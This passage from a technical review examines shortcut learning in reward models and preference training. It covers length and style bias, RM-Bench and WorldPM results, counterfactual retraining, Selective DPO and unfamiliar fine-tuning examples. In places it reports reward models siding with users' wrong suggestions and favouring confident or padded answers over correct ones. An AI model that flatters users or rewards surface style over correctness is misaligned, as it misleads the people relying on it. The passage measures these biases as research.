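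Memorizing usually takes repeated exposure. Sagawa's result comes from networks that had fitted every training example, whereas Wang's reward models were trained on each pair only once. A 1-billion-parameter model trained for many rounds on a few thousand pairs may be too weak to detect the features the judge relied on, yet still have ample capacity to memorize the exceptions.

### Newer experiments

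Two experiments from October 2026 complicate the idea that more scale or more data solves the problem. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) taught language models facts about eight invented creatures or objects, grouped into categories by shared properties. The names and properties were made-up words that the models could not have seen before. They then checked whether a property learned for one member of a category carried over to another. It did, and more strongly in models with more pretraining. But with the amount of data fixed, the effect weakened as model size increased from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters in the Pythia family and from 1 to 7 billion in OLMo 2. The larger Pythia models also memorized the individual facts faster. These results support the memorization explanation in language models and agree with Warstadt and colleagues about pretraining,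 although the experiment did not test shortcuts.

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) trained networks on data containing several features of known predictivity and availability. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, had a stronger simplicity bias than plainer networks. This made them less prone to overfitting and better at learning from noisy data. Extra training examples could slow a transformer's learning enough to reduce its final accuracy. This effect was weaker when training time grew with the dataset, and more data then let transformers learn harder features.

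*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts when a network should abandon a shortcut. It treats learning as compression, which means minimizing the total bits needed to describe a rule and the labels that the rule leaves uncertain. A more complex rule lowers this total only when there are enough examples for the bits it saves on labels to exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. For instance, a shortcut that is right 70% of the time leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty per label, so a perfect rule that takes 10,000 more bits to describe gives a lower total after about 11,300 examples. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, the perfect rule needs about 21,300 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple to complex features in the order the theory predicted. A small model that still relies on a proxy may therefore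 simply have seen too few pairs.

The closest successor on preference data is *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), by Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues. They planted irrelevant features in either 10% or 90% of the training data. In one dataset, correct answers contained a random date and incorrect ones did not. They trained 162 Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using DPO, a related preference method called KTO, or direct imitation of the correct answers. Planting the features in more of the data sometimes reduced accuracy, but in mathematics it made little difference or helped slightly. On some tasks that involved answering questions about a document, imitation reached accuracies of roughly 0.40 to 0.48, against 0.30 to 0.34 for the preference methods.

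Shuieh and colleagues saw a hint that larger models are more robust, but they call their evidence on size inconclusive. They scored whether the final answers were correct, so a model that had learned to insert needless dates could still pass. The older designs, in which the two features point to opposite labels at test time, measure reliance on the shortcut more directly.

### From planted features to moral ones

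Many proxies in reward models closely resemble planted features. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, verbosity, confidence markers and template-like phrases. Tang and colleagues found that even a writing style, such as Shakespearean English, can work as a shortcut.

A correlation in real data does not prove that a model uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looked for surface features that predicted the label in a dataset of sentence pairs, then edited each feature out while keeping the meaning and checked whether the model's prediction changed. BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of the ten features, while RoBERTa relied on only six. On a sentiment task, the same method found no feature that the model relied on. The paper also found correlations between surface features and labels in RewardBench 2, but did not test whether reward models rely on them.

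The judged quality is harder to build into training data than the proxy. A program can generate thousands of sentences whose main verb ends in "ing" and label every one correctly. Whether an answer neglects the father's wishes depends on the whole situation, and thoughtful judges may disagree. Warstadt and colleagues expect features that combine grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world to need more data than the ones they tested. They had to drop a task on recognizing antonyms because only the released RoBERTa could do it, even with no competing feature. The thresholds of 0.1% or 5% in these experiments are therefore no guide to how many counterexamples a moral quality would need. The control test can also be used for value judgments, but someone has to write and check pairs that differ in the moral quality while length, tone and format stay the same.

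## Reward models of different sizes: how far they lean on length and style

Reward models are a better test of the effect of size than most of the networks in the previous section, because developers have trained reward models of different sizes on the same preference pairs. The largest comparison is WorldPM, the Qwen team's study of reward models trained on StackExchange votes. Some of its results show the effect of model size, and others show only the effect of longer training.

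### Fifteen million pairs from a question-and-answer site

Wang and colleagues built each pair from two randomly sampled answers to the same question and labeled the one with more net votes as chosen. They trained every model on the same pairs, with the same learning rate and batch size. They tracked the loss on twelve outside test sets, which they sorted into three groups.

The first group contains the planted errors and off-topic answers that models of every size got better at marking down. Wang and colleagues conclude from this steady improvement that a reward model's tendency to favor well-written but flawed answers may come from too little training data.

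The second group contrasts correct and incorrect answers to questions about programming, mathematics and science, and about following instructions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of the six sets. The 7-billion model improved slightly on basic programming and on following instructions, but its loss rose on harder sets such as graduate-level science. The 72-billion model improved on all six. The data and settings were the same, so these differences are due to size. Undertraining is an unlikely explanation for the 7-billion model's rising loss, because more training made it worse. But a larger model also starts with more knowledge from pretraining. The smaller models may have been able to learn to prefer correct answers, but not known enough chemistry, for example, to tell which answers were correct.

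The third group is the closest to value judgments. Its labels come from users of Chatbot Arena (a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models), trained annotators for the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4. More training did not lower the loss at any model size. The smallest model did worse than the other two, which performed about the same.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the labels favored style. To test this, they fitted a formula that predicts the label from the reward model's score difference and the differences between the two responses in length, lists, headers and bold text. With style accounted for, the 72-billion model beat the 7-billion one on two of the three label sources and stayed slightly behind on GPT-4's labels. The labels' bias toward style does not fully explain the missing trend, because the correction barely changed the results on HelpSteer2, where more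 training had not helped either. Perhaps votes on a mostly technical site contain little about what HelpSteer2's annotators valued, but a 7-billion model trained only on votes from the mathematics board did about as well on general preference tests as one trained on the whole site.

### How the reliance on length shrank

Wang and colleagues measured reliance on length with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. They calculated how strongly an answer being longer correlated with the model preferring it, and how strongly it correlated with the voters preferring it. The correlation was higher for the model, but it tended to fall as training and model size increased. Formatting marks showed the same pattern more weakly.

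The early accuracies of 82% where the chosen answer was longer and 57% where it was shorter concern training time only. They also show that length was never the whole story, since a model using nothing else would have scored 100% and 0%. A simple calculation separates the two influences. Suppose the model's preference in each pair is the sum of a quality signal q, a pull s toward the longer answer, and random scatter that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then

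accuracy where the better answer is longer = Φ(q + s)

accuracy where the better answer is shorter = Φ(q − s)

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. The two accuracies give q = 0.55 and s = 0.37. If the two kinds of pair are equally hard, the quality signal was already stronger than the pull of length at this early stage, and without that pull the model would have been right about 71% of the time on both. The first accuracy later stayed level while the second rose, which in this calculation can happen only if q grows and s shrinks by the same amount. The model was therefore both seeing more and leaning less on length.

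Wang and colleagues had their 7- and 72-billion-parameter reward models pick the best of 256 answers to each prompt. The answers the models picked got shorter on average during training, and the larger model picked shorter answers than the smaller one.

### Subtle errors against attractive style

In forum data, a longer answer may also be a better one, because its author took more trouble. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates length from quality. In one example, the correct answer explains Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. One wrong answer differs only in saying "entanglement" instead, and a second, longer wrong answer adds a remark about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the three answers 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, in that order. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply a probability of about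 0.50 that the correct answer is preferred to the first wrong one, and 0.54 that the longer wrong answer is preferred to the correct one.

RM-Bench contains 1,327 such prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the answers. Each right or wrong answer has a concise version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting. The right answer has the richer style in "easy" comparisons, the styles match in "normal" ones, and the wrong answer has the richer style in "hard" ones. A model that judged only by style and preferred the richer one would score 100%, 50% and 0%, respectively.

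In 2024, the best model that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested had 8 billion parameters and scored 70.1% overall, while a 340-billion-parameter model scored 69.5%. The two models came from different developers and were trained on different data, so the comparison shows that training can outweigh a fortyfold difference in size, but it gives little evidence about the effect of size alone. On the hard comparisons, leading models scored only 46.6%, which is worse than guessing. Models trained with DPO did better on this test than comparable ordinary reward models, the reverse of what Razin and colleagues found on paraphrases. The test is still in use, for example in *RightDiff* (2026).

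In a cleaner comparison from WorldPM, Wang and colleagues trained 7- and 72-billion-parameter reward models directly on three public preference datasets, without the forum data, and tested them on RM-Bench's planted factual errors. They scored each model with and without their correction for style.

| Training data | 7B, uncorrected | 72B, uncorrected | 7B, corrected | 72B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
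| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 51.9% | 77.5% | 78.3% | 81.0% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | 57.4% | 70.9% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | 57.0% | 77.1% | 82.2% | 85.7% |

Judged by its uncorrected scores, the smaller model could hardly detect factual errors, but the corrected scores suggest that it detected most of those the larger model did and that its preference for style masked this. However, the correction fits its weights to the test's own labels, and the wrong answers in this test are longer on average (489 tokens against 423 in the formatted version). The formula can therefore gain accuracy for both models just by penalizing length, so the 7-billion-parameter model probably detected less than its corrected scores imply.

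Training the 7-billion-parameter model on the forum pairs before HelpSteer2 raised its uncorrected accuracy from 51.9% to 65.1%. The same extra training did not improve the 72-billion-parameter model. This result would be expected if the smaller model had been limited by too few training pairs rather than by its size.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million curated preference pairs. People checked a small set of pairs, which language models then used as examples to label many more. The researchers also searched for new pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong. The table gives RM-Bench results for the four models built on Qwen3, the strongest one built on Llama, and a version of that Llama model that used the full collection of 40 million pairs. The last two columns apply the calculation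 above to the easy and hard scores.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Quality signal q | Pull of style s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 1.49 | 0.39 |
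| Llama 3.1, 8B, 40 million pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 1.75 | 0.23 |

Φ(q) is within three points of each normal score, even though the calculation does not use those scores, so the split is at least roughly right. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised the hard score by 15 points, because the quality signal grew by about a third and the pull of style shrank by about a quarter. Going from 0.6 to 1.7 billion raised it by five points because the larger model was better at spotting errors, while the pull of style stayed the same.

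The base model mattered at least as much as size. Replacing Qwen3 with Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters added 16 points on the hard comparisons, as much as the whole range of Qwen3 sizes, and almost all of the gain came from a stronger quality signal. Adding data to the Llama model then cut the influence of style by 40%. A better base model may improve perception of quality, and more data may reduce reliance on shortcuts, but each conclusion rests on a single comparison, and the scores combine four quite different subjects.

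RM-Bench also tests error detection more than value judgment. Most of its wrong answers contain a false fact, a bug or a miscalculation. Only the safety prompts involve a value judgment, a fairly coarse one about whether to refuse. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) includes moral comparisons based on utilitarianism, and finds that every reward model in its length analysis preferred the longer candidate. Ten extra tokens multiplied a candidate's odds of winning by roughly two to four. Even so, the models' estimated accuracy at equal length was within three percentage points of their actual accuracy. A reward model can therefore clearly favor longer answers without that bias explaining many of its mistakes on a given test.

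### The same training at 0.6 and 8 billion parameters

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) looked for known biases in five reward models, including two of the Skywork models. These two share a training pipeline and a base family, Qwen3, but one is thirteen times the size of the other.

| Measure | 0.6B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a concise correct solution to a wrong one | 79.3% | 84.9% |
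| Prefers a padded correct solution to a wrong one | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | 30.6 points | 23.1 points |
| Sides with a user who suggests a wrong answer | 43.1% | 23.7% |
| Sides with a user who suggests the right answer | 84.0% | 95.9% |

The first two rows come from school mathematics problems. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184, until a language model padded the correct ones to 477. Padding raised the rate at which an older reward model, built on DeBERTa, chose the correct solution from 50% to 84%, which is the familiar length bias. It made both Skywork models less likely to choose the correct solution, and the larger one lost slightly more accuracy. Fein and colleagues think that developers overcorrected when they curated their data to remove the old bias. On that explanation, the new bias comes from the data, and there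 is no sign that a larger model resists it better.

On RM-Bench, the same two models gave higher scores to longer, formatted answers. That may not contradict this result, because the extra length is of a different kind. RM-Bench's longer answers add detail to a very short summary, whereas the padded solutions spell out steps that were already there. A reward model could easily score detail higher and padding lower, in which case the term "length bias" covers at least two separate preferences.

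Fein and colleagues tested hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. Averaged over four question sets, the 0.6-billion-parameter model preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one 72% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter model did so 47% of the time. Part of that gap arises because the smaller model made more mistakes even when no answer was hedged.

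They then tried to remove the bias without retraining. They averaged each model's internal states for hedged answers and for direct ones, took the difference as a direction, and removed the component along that direction from each new internal state. The penalty for hedging almost vanished in both models. The 0.6-billion model also now tended to prefer direct wording on questions it had judged correctly and hedged wording on questions it had got wrong. It already had some information about its own reliability, but a learned preference for confidence had masked it. Removing a similar direction for padding raised its accuracy on the padded solutions from 67.5% to 75.9%. So neither bias was due only to the small model's limited capacity.

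Agreement with the user looks more like an effect of size. Fein and colleagues used only questions that the model judged correctly when the user made no suggestion, so its errors after a wrong suggestion should not come from an inability to judge the question. But the small model also switched away from the right answer 16% of the time when the user had suggested it. Some of its original judgments must have been right by luck or by a narrow margin, and some of its apparent agreement is probably instability. Training also mattered at least as much as size. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Allen Institute for AI favored a user's wrong answer 58% of the time, more often than the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model. Subtracting a direction did not work here, because it reduced useful agreement along with the harmful kind. A later section on sycophancy covers where this tendency comes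 from.

### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

If a reward model has learned a shortcut from its data, better data should remove it without a larger model. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness.

The researchers first measured the problem with counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of answers that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add a feature such as jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because GPT-4o's own habits affect both rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers then compared the majority verdicts with the preferences of four reward models of 2, 3, 8 and 27 billion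 parameters, all trained on the same 80,000 pairs.

The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They chose the longer answer 60% of the time, while people chose it 34%. Across the five features, the average correlation between an answer having the feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues averaged their results over the four reward models, so the results don't show whether the 2-billion-parameter model was worse than the 27-billion one. Separate results for each model would still have been hard to interpret, because the models come from two base families and two reward-model projects.

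Length gave the most puzzling result. It correlated at −0.09 with the human verdicts and +0.67 with the models' verdicts. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, length correlated about as weakly with the human choice as it did on the test pairs. The models therefore cannot have formed their preference simply because the longer answer usually won in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues believe that training magnifies slight imbalances. The models could also have acquired the preference in pretraining, or learned to rely on length because it is easy to extract, as Hermann and colleagues found with image backgrounds.

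For the retraining, they took pairs from the original data in which neither answer had the feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. Between 500 and 1,000 of these new pairs per feature, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary ones, were enough to lower the average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. The improvement was uneven:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval |
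|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattering agreement | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the first two changes are clearly different from zero. The models did not initially over-reward lists or flattery. They already penalized flattery more than people did, so training them against it moved them further from human judgments.

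The results for vagueness and jargon are good evidence against a capacity limit of one kind. A thousand pairs or fewer changed the preference while the number of parameters stayed the same, so size had not forced these models to favor jargon. Whether they learned to judge jargon better is another matter, and the published percentages allow a rough check. Before retraining, the models chose the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs and people chose it in 20.9%. Had the models picked at random at that rate, they would have disagreed with people in

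0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 = 48.5%

of cases. Retraining on jargon lowered the models' rate by 25.8 points, to 21.7%, and random picking at the new rate gives 33.5%. That is a drop of 15 points, close to the 17 that Bharadwaj and colleagues observed. For length, the same calculation predicts a drop of 5 points, against 3.4 observed.

So the models may have learned to choose jargon less often without learning when people find it useful. The retrained models still disagreed with people in at least a third of the jargon pairs, whereas a rule of always rejecting jargon would have disagreed in a fifth. These estimates are rough, because there were about 100 test pairs per feature. The new training pairs are unlikely to have taught the models when jargon is useful, because the answer with added jargon was always the rejected one. Testing whether a 2-billion-parameter model can learn this would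 require training it on pairs where the technical answer is sometimes better, and comparing it with a larger model trained on the same pairs.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) offers a remedy that requires no new answers. It reweights existing training pairs and retrains the reward model. Even a crude version based only on length, which gave less weight to pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer, raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that fixing one shortcut may lead a model to rely on another when optimization begins, a problem discussed in a later section.

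All these remedies require someone to know which feature is the shortcut. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that this knowledge is sometimes unnecessary. If many people label the data, all of them respond to the qualities that matter, and no irrelevant feature influences every one of them, then under some further assumptions a learner can recover the relevant qualities from what the labelers have in common. But the learner can't distinguish an irrelevant feature that influences every labeler from a relevant one. This is a problem for the usual way of training small models, in which one large model labels all the pairs, because any irrelevant feature that influences that model influences every label.

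## Training on preference pairs that are too hard for the model

A small student model trained on a large model's judgments will be unable to reproduce the labels for some preference pairs. Gao and colleagues argue that these pairs harm the student because they exceed its capacity. Their paper tests that explanation more directly than any other paper discussed so far.

### Measuring how hard a pair is

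A pair's learned step is the point in training after which the model's DPO score for the chosen answer stays more than 0.4 above its score for the rejected one. A lead of 0.4 implies a probability of only 60% that the chosen answer is preferred. Gao and colleagues measured learned steps on pairs held out of training, so that a pair would not look easy just because the model had seen it early. They followed 300 such pairs through 40 training runs, ten for each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models learned some pairs almost at once and needed more than 900 steps for others. The order in which they learned the pairs was similar across runs and models.

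Checking every pair after every step takes a lot of compute, so for larger experiments they used validation loss instead. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on one half with DPO, and computed its DPO loss on each pair in the other half. Each pair's difficulty was its average loss over three random splits. The two measures had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93.

The shared order shows that difficulty is not random, but limited capacity may not be the cause. Models of 2 and 9 billion parameters would also struggle with the same pairs if the labels were doubtful.

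### What the hardest pairs do to training

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues used Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which had been trained to follow instructions but not yet on preferences. They trained each model on UltraFeedback and on a cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs from Argilla, a data company. Some runs used all the pairs in random order, some ordered them from easiest to hardest, and others used only the easiest 50% or 60%, also in random order. The trained models answered 805 questions, and a separate reward model, ArmoRM, compared their answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

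In the sorted runs, performance declined once training reached the hard pairs. Models trained only on easy pairs did about equally well whether those pairs were sorted or shuffled, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones. The 9.4% fall in win rate mentioned in the first section was on UltraFeedback. The fall was smaller on the Argilla pairs, and Gao and colleagues note that UltraFeedback contains more labeling errors.

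They tested three other explanations, using only Mistral 7B and the Argilla pairs. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% did not help. Mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch of a sorted run did not help either, so the model was probably not just forgetting the easy pairs as training moved on to the hard ones. Raising or lowering the learning rate neither prevented nor delayed the decline.

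In the size experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the Argilla pairs, with ten runs each. They fitted a parabola to the win rates at different shares of the data and took its peak as the best share to keep, which was 64% for the 3-billion model, 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model. Pairs that were hard for the largest model were usually hard for the smaller ones too, but the larger models could use more of them, as a capacity limit would predict. A 7-billion model did slightly worse when the pairs were ordered by a 3-billion model's losses than when they were ordered by its own.

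However, the difference between 64% and 81% is only about 1,200 pairs, and the position of each peak depends on the fitted curve. Keeping more data also means more training steps, and the smallest model's performance may have started to decline after fewer steps. The learning-rate control does not rule this out, because it used a different model.

### What a high loss picks out

Validation loss is also an awkward measure of whether a model can distinguish the two answers in a pair. A model that scores both answers equally has a loss of 0.69, and its loss is higher only if it scores the rejected answer above the chosen one. The pairs with the highest loss are therefore those where the model strongly favors the rejected answer, while pairs whose answers it scores equally fall in the middle.

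The longer answer won in 900 of the first section's thousand pairs. A model that detects only length has a loss of 0.11 on each of those 900 pairs and 2.30 on each of the other 100. The 900 therefore look easy, although the model hasn't learned the judge's reasons for choosing those answers. Removing the tenth of the pairs with the highest loss would remove every pair that could have corrected the model, leaving a dataset in which the longer answer always wins.

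It is unclear how far this happened in practice. Gao and colleagues compared easy, medium and hard pairs by answer length, the difference in length within each pair, and scores from ArmoRM and GPT-4. Hard pairs tended to have longer answers and labels that disagreed with the scores, but the groups overlapped too much for any measure to predict difficulty well. If length had been the models' main proxy, the difference in length should have separated the groups more clearly.

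The paper's examples suggest that tone and labeling errors affected how hard a pair was for the model. In the three easiest Argilla pairs for Mistral 7B, the rejected answer imitates an excited child, giggling and bouncing, while the chosen one is plain. In some of the hardest pairs, the chosen answer is the more effusive one. One prompt asks for punctuation in a line about a ferry trip. The rejected answer supplies it, and the chosen one adds a long, unrequested description of the coast. Another prompt asks whether a sentence about World Cup tickets follows from a passage. The rejected answer is "Yes", and the chosen one is chatty and talks about passports. Gao and colleagues consider both labels wrong, so the model's disagreement with them was reasonable.

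Pairs near the 60% mark, where performance began to decline, fit the capacity explanation better. Their labels are correct, but recognizing the right answer requires skills such as adding a fifteen-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino.

Reversing the labels was a weak test for errors. If 30% of the hard labels are wrong, reversing them all makes 70% wrong, and if a pair is a toss-up for the judge, the reversed label is a toss-up too. A better test, on UltraFeedback, corrected only the labels that ArmoRM identified as wrong. This raised win rates by less than one point, so outright errors are probably not the main cause. Toss-ups could still be the main cause, since they seem to be common. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in about half the pairs in both datasets, the two answers' ratings differed by less than one point.

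### What models gain and lose without the hard pairs

Gao and colleagues used their finding to build Selective DPO, which drops the hardest half of UltraFeedback and trains on the rest from easy to hard. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, which uses the same 805 questions but with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Mistral 7B won 28.9% of comparisons with Selective DPO, compared with 12.5% with ordinary DPO, and Llama 3 8B won 25.3%, compared with 15.5%. The gains shrink by about 30% when the benchmark corrects for answer length, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favor longer answers.

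Removing the hard pairs can also weaken some of a model's skills. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to format, because the model often gave the right number in a conversational style that did not match the format the test required. They also note that the hard pairs Selective DPO removes often include mathematical ones. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%, so the extra pairs evidently helped the model even though the stricter cutoff had excluded them as too hard.

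A lower win rate does not show what a model learned from the hard pairs. The model may have memorized them, moved toward a default answer, or started to write worse because training disturbed its word probabilities. The hard pairs probably harmed more than its writing, since models trained with Selective DPO also ranked held-out pairs more accurately than those trained with DPO. But Gao and colleagues did not use counterfactual pairs, which could have shown whether the hard pairs made a model rely more on a proxy.

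### Disputes about the cause

Pang and colleagues agree that hard pairs can do harm but blame the training method. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so training can widen the gap while making both answers less probable. This effect, called likelihood displacement, is most common when the two answers are similar. Pang and colleagues therefore used DPO only on pairs with a clear difference in ratings. On the remaining 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs, they trained the model to imitate the chosen answer and left out the rejected one.

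With Llama 3 8B, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 9.4% to 14.4%. The method also beat dropping the hard pairs on that measure, but it scored below DPO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. The chosen answers in hard pairs can therefore be useful even when DPO does not learn well from them. But imitating those answers involves no comparison, so the gain does not show that the model learned why the judge preferred them.

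Pang and colleagues also repeated the comparison between DPO and Selective DPO, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Study and model | DPO | Selective DPO | DPO, length-controlled | Selective DPO, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
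| Pang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 30.4% | 9.4% | 8.9% |

In the repeat, Selective DPO's advantage disappeared once the benchmark corrected for length. With Mistral 7B, its length-controlled win rate was also lower than DPO's (3.9% against 5.1%). The choice of judge may explain part of the disagreement. Still, much of the apparent success of a method that removes hard pairs may come from longer answers.

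Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, found similar harm from hard prompts. They had a model write ten answers to each prompt and classed the prompt as hard if a reward model gave the answers a low average score. For training, they paired the best and worst of five answers by the same model. The instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1, reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.2% when trained on the hardest quarter of prompts and 29.5% when trained on an equal number of easier prompts.

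For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a stronger model, the difference was very small, at 34.3% against 34.8%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to greater capacity, but both models have 8 billion parameters and differ in their earlier training, so the result is evidence against a limit set by size. Replacing the chosen answers to hard prompts with better ones, including some from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, did not help Tülu overall. In one setting, its length-controlled win rate fell from 34.4% to 26.1%.

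Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite of Selective DPO. They used a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO to score the pairs, then kept the 10% in which the chosen answer had the smallest lead over the rejected one or scored below it. On UltraFeedback, training Tülu 3 8B on these pairs gave a length-controlled win rate of 18.4%, the same as training on the full dataset. On another preference dataset, the selected pairs gave 20.6%, compared with 18.1% for the full dataset. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that such pairs exceed an 8-billion-parameter model's capacity.

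These results may reflect the benchmark more, though. Tülu started at 2.6%, and training on a random tenth of UltraFeedback raised it to 17.5%, so almost any few thousand pairs would have produced most of the improvement. Selective DPO did worst in this comparison, at 16.7%, but Qi and colleagues allowed it only 10% of the data, and Gao's team had already found that keeping too little data hurts performance. Scoring the pairs with other models, including one with 2 billion parameters, barely changed the results, which again suggests that much of a pair's difficulty comes from the pair itself.

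### Learning from the difference between weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* looks at pairs in which neither answer is better than what the student can already write. In its experiment with bold sections, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model initially wrote 5.9 sections per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three sections lowered the number to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a three-section answer was preferred to a two-section one raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading.

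A formula in Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps explain how so small a difference can have so large an effect. Let π_w be the distribution of chosen answers and π_l that of rejected ones. If the two answers in a pair are independent draws, the model that minimizes the DPO loss gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

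Suppose chosen and rejected answers differ only in a feature that appears in 60% of the chosen ones and 40% of the rejected ones. The ideal DPO solution multiplies the odds of that feature by 2.25 when β is 1, and by 2.25 to the tenth power, or about 3,300, when β is 0.1. Actual training usually stops well short of this optimum. But the formula applies equally to quality and to proxies for it, so if the chosen answers hedge slightly more often than the rejected ones, the model could learn to hedge much more often.

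The method also improved general ability. The researchers trained Tülu 3 8B, without a judge, to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu data, which used answers from much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, gave 63.0. GPT-4o's choices matched the size-based labels on only 80.5% of pairs, so the model learned well despite many doubtful labels.

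*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also proves, for a simple linear classifier, that a student can usually learn from the difference between two teachers less accurate than itself. The proof assumes that some setting of the student's weights classifies every case correctly, so it does not cover students limited by capacity.

Pan and colleagues give less weight to the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. In their experiments, improving the chosen answers consistently improved the results, while the quality of the rejected answers mattered little. In the Tülu experiments, a chosen answer much worse than the student's own limited the gain, but quality above the student's level added little. The average difference in quality between the two answers mattered more. Gains grew with it up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale and then leveled off.

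Two of the 21 datasets in those experiments made Tülu worse. In both, the chosen answers came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from Qwen models with 32 or 14 billion parameters. The probabilities of chosen and rejected answers both fell during training, and the researchers suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid good answers. The siblings example poses a similar problem for a small student, because both answers are good and the better one adds a single consideration. But the rejected answers in these two datasets were both strong and close in quality to the chosen ones, so the experiment doesn't show which of these properties caused the harm.

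## Labels the model cannot work out: guessing, hedging and refusing

Win rates show that hard pairs can harm a model, but they don't show what it learns to write when it cannot work out the right label. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* by changing the labels on such examples. Their paper gives the clearest account of how a default answer forms, although they used an old model, Llama 2 7B, and factual questions instead of value judgments.

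### The best blind guess

Kang and colleagues call a question unfamiliar if it requires knowledge that the pretrained model lacks. To find such questions, they tested the pretrained model after showing it a few worked examples. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions, they treated a question as less familiar the less probability the model gave the correct letter. On TriviaQA, which has short-answer trivia questions, they treated a question as less familiar the more wrong answers the model gave in 12 attempts.

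Fine-tuning does little to help the model answer such questions one by one. The model can still lower its loss by learning what kind of label they tend to have, and the best it can do is respond to all of them in the same way:

P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, s_i)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, s_i is the label or reward attached to example i, and L is the training loss. P_unf does not depend on the question. Kang and colleagues call it an intelligent "blind guess" and predicted that a trained model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

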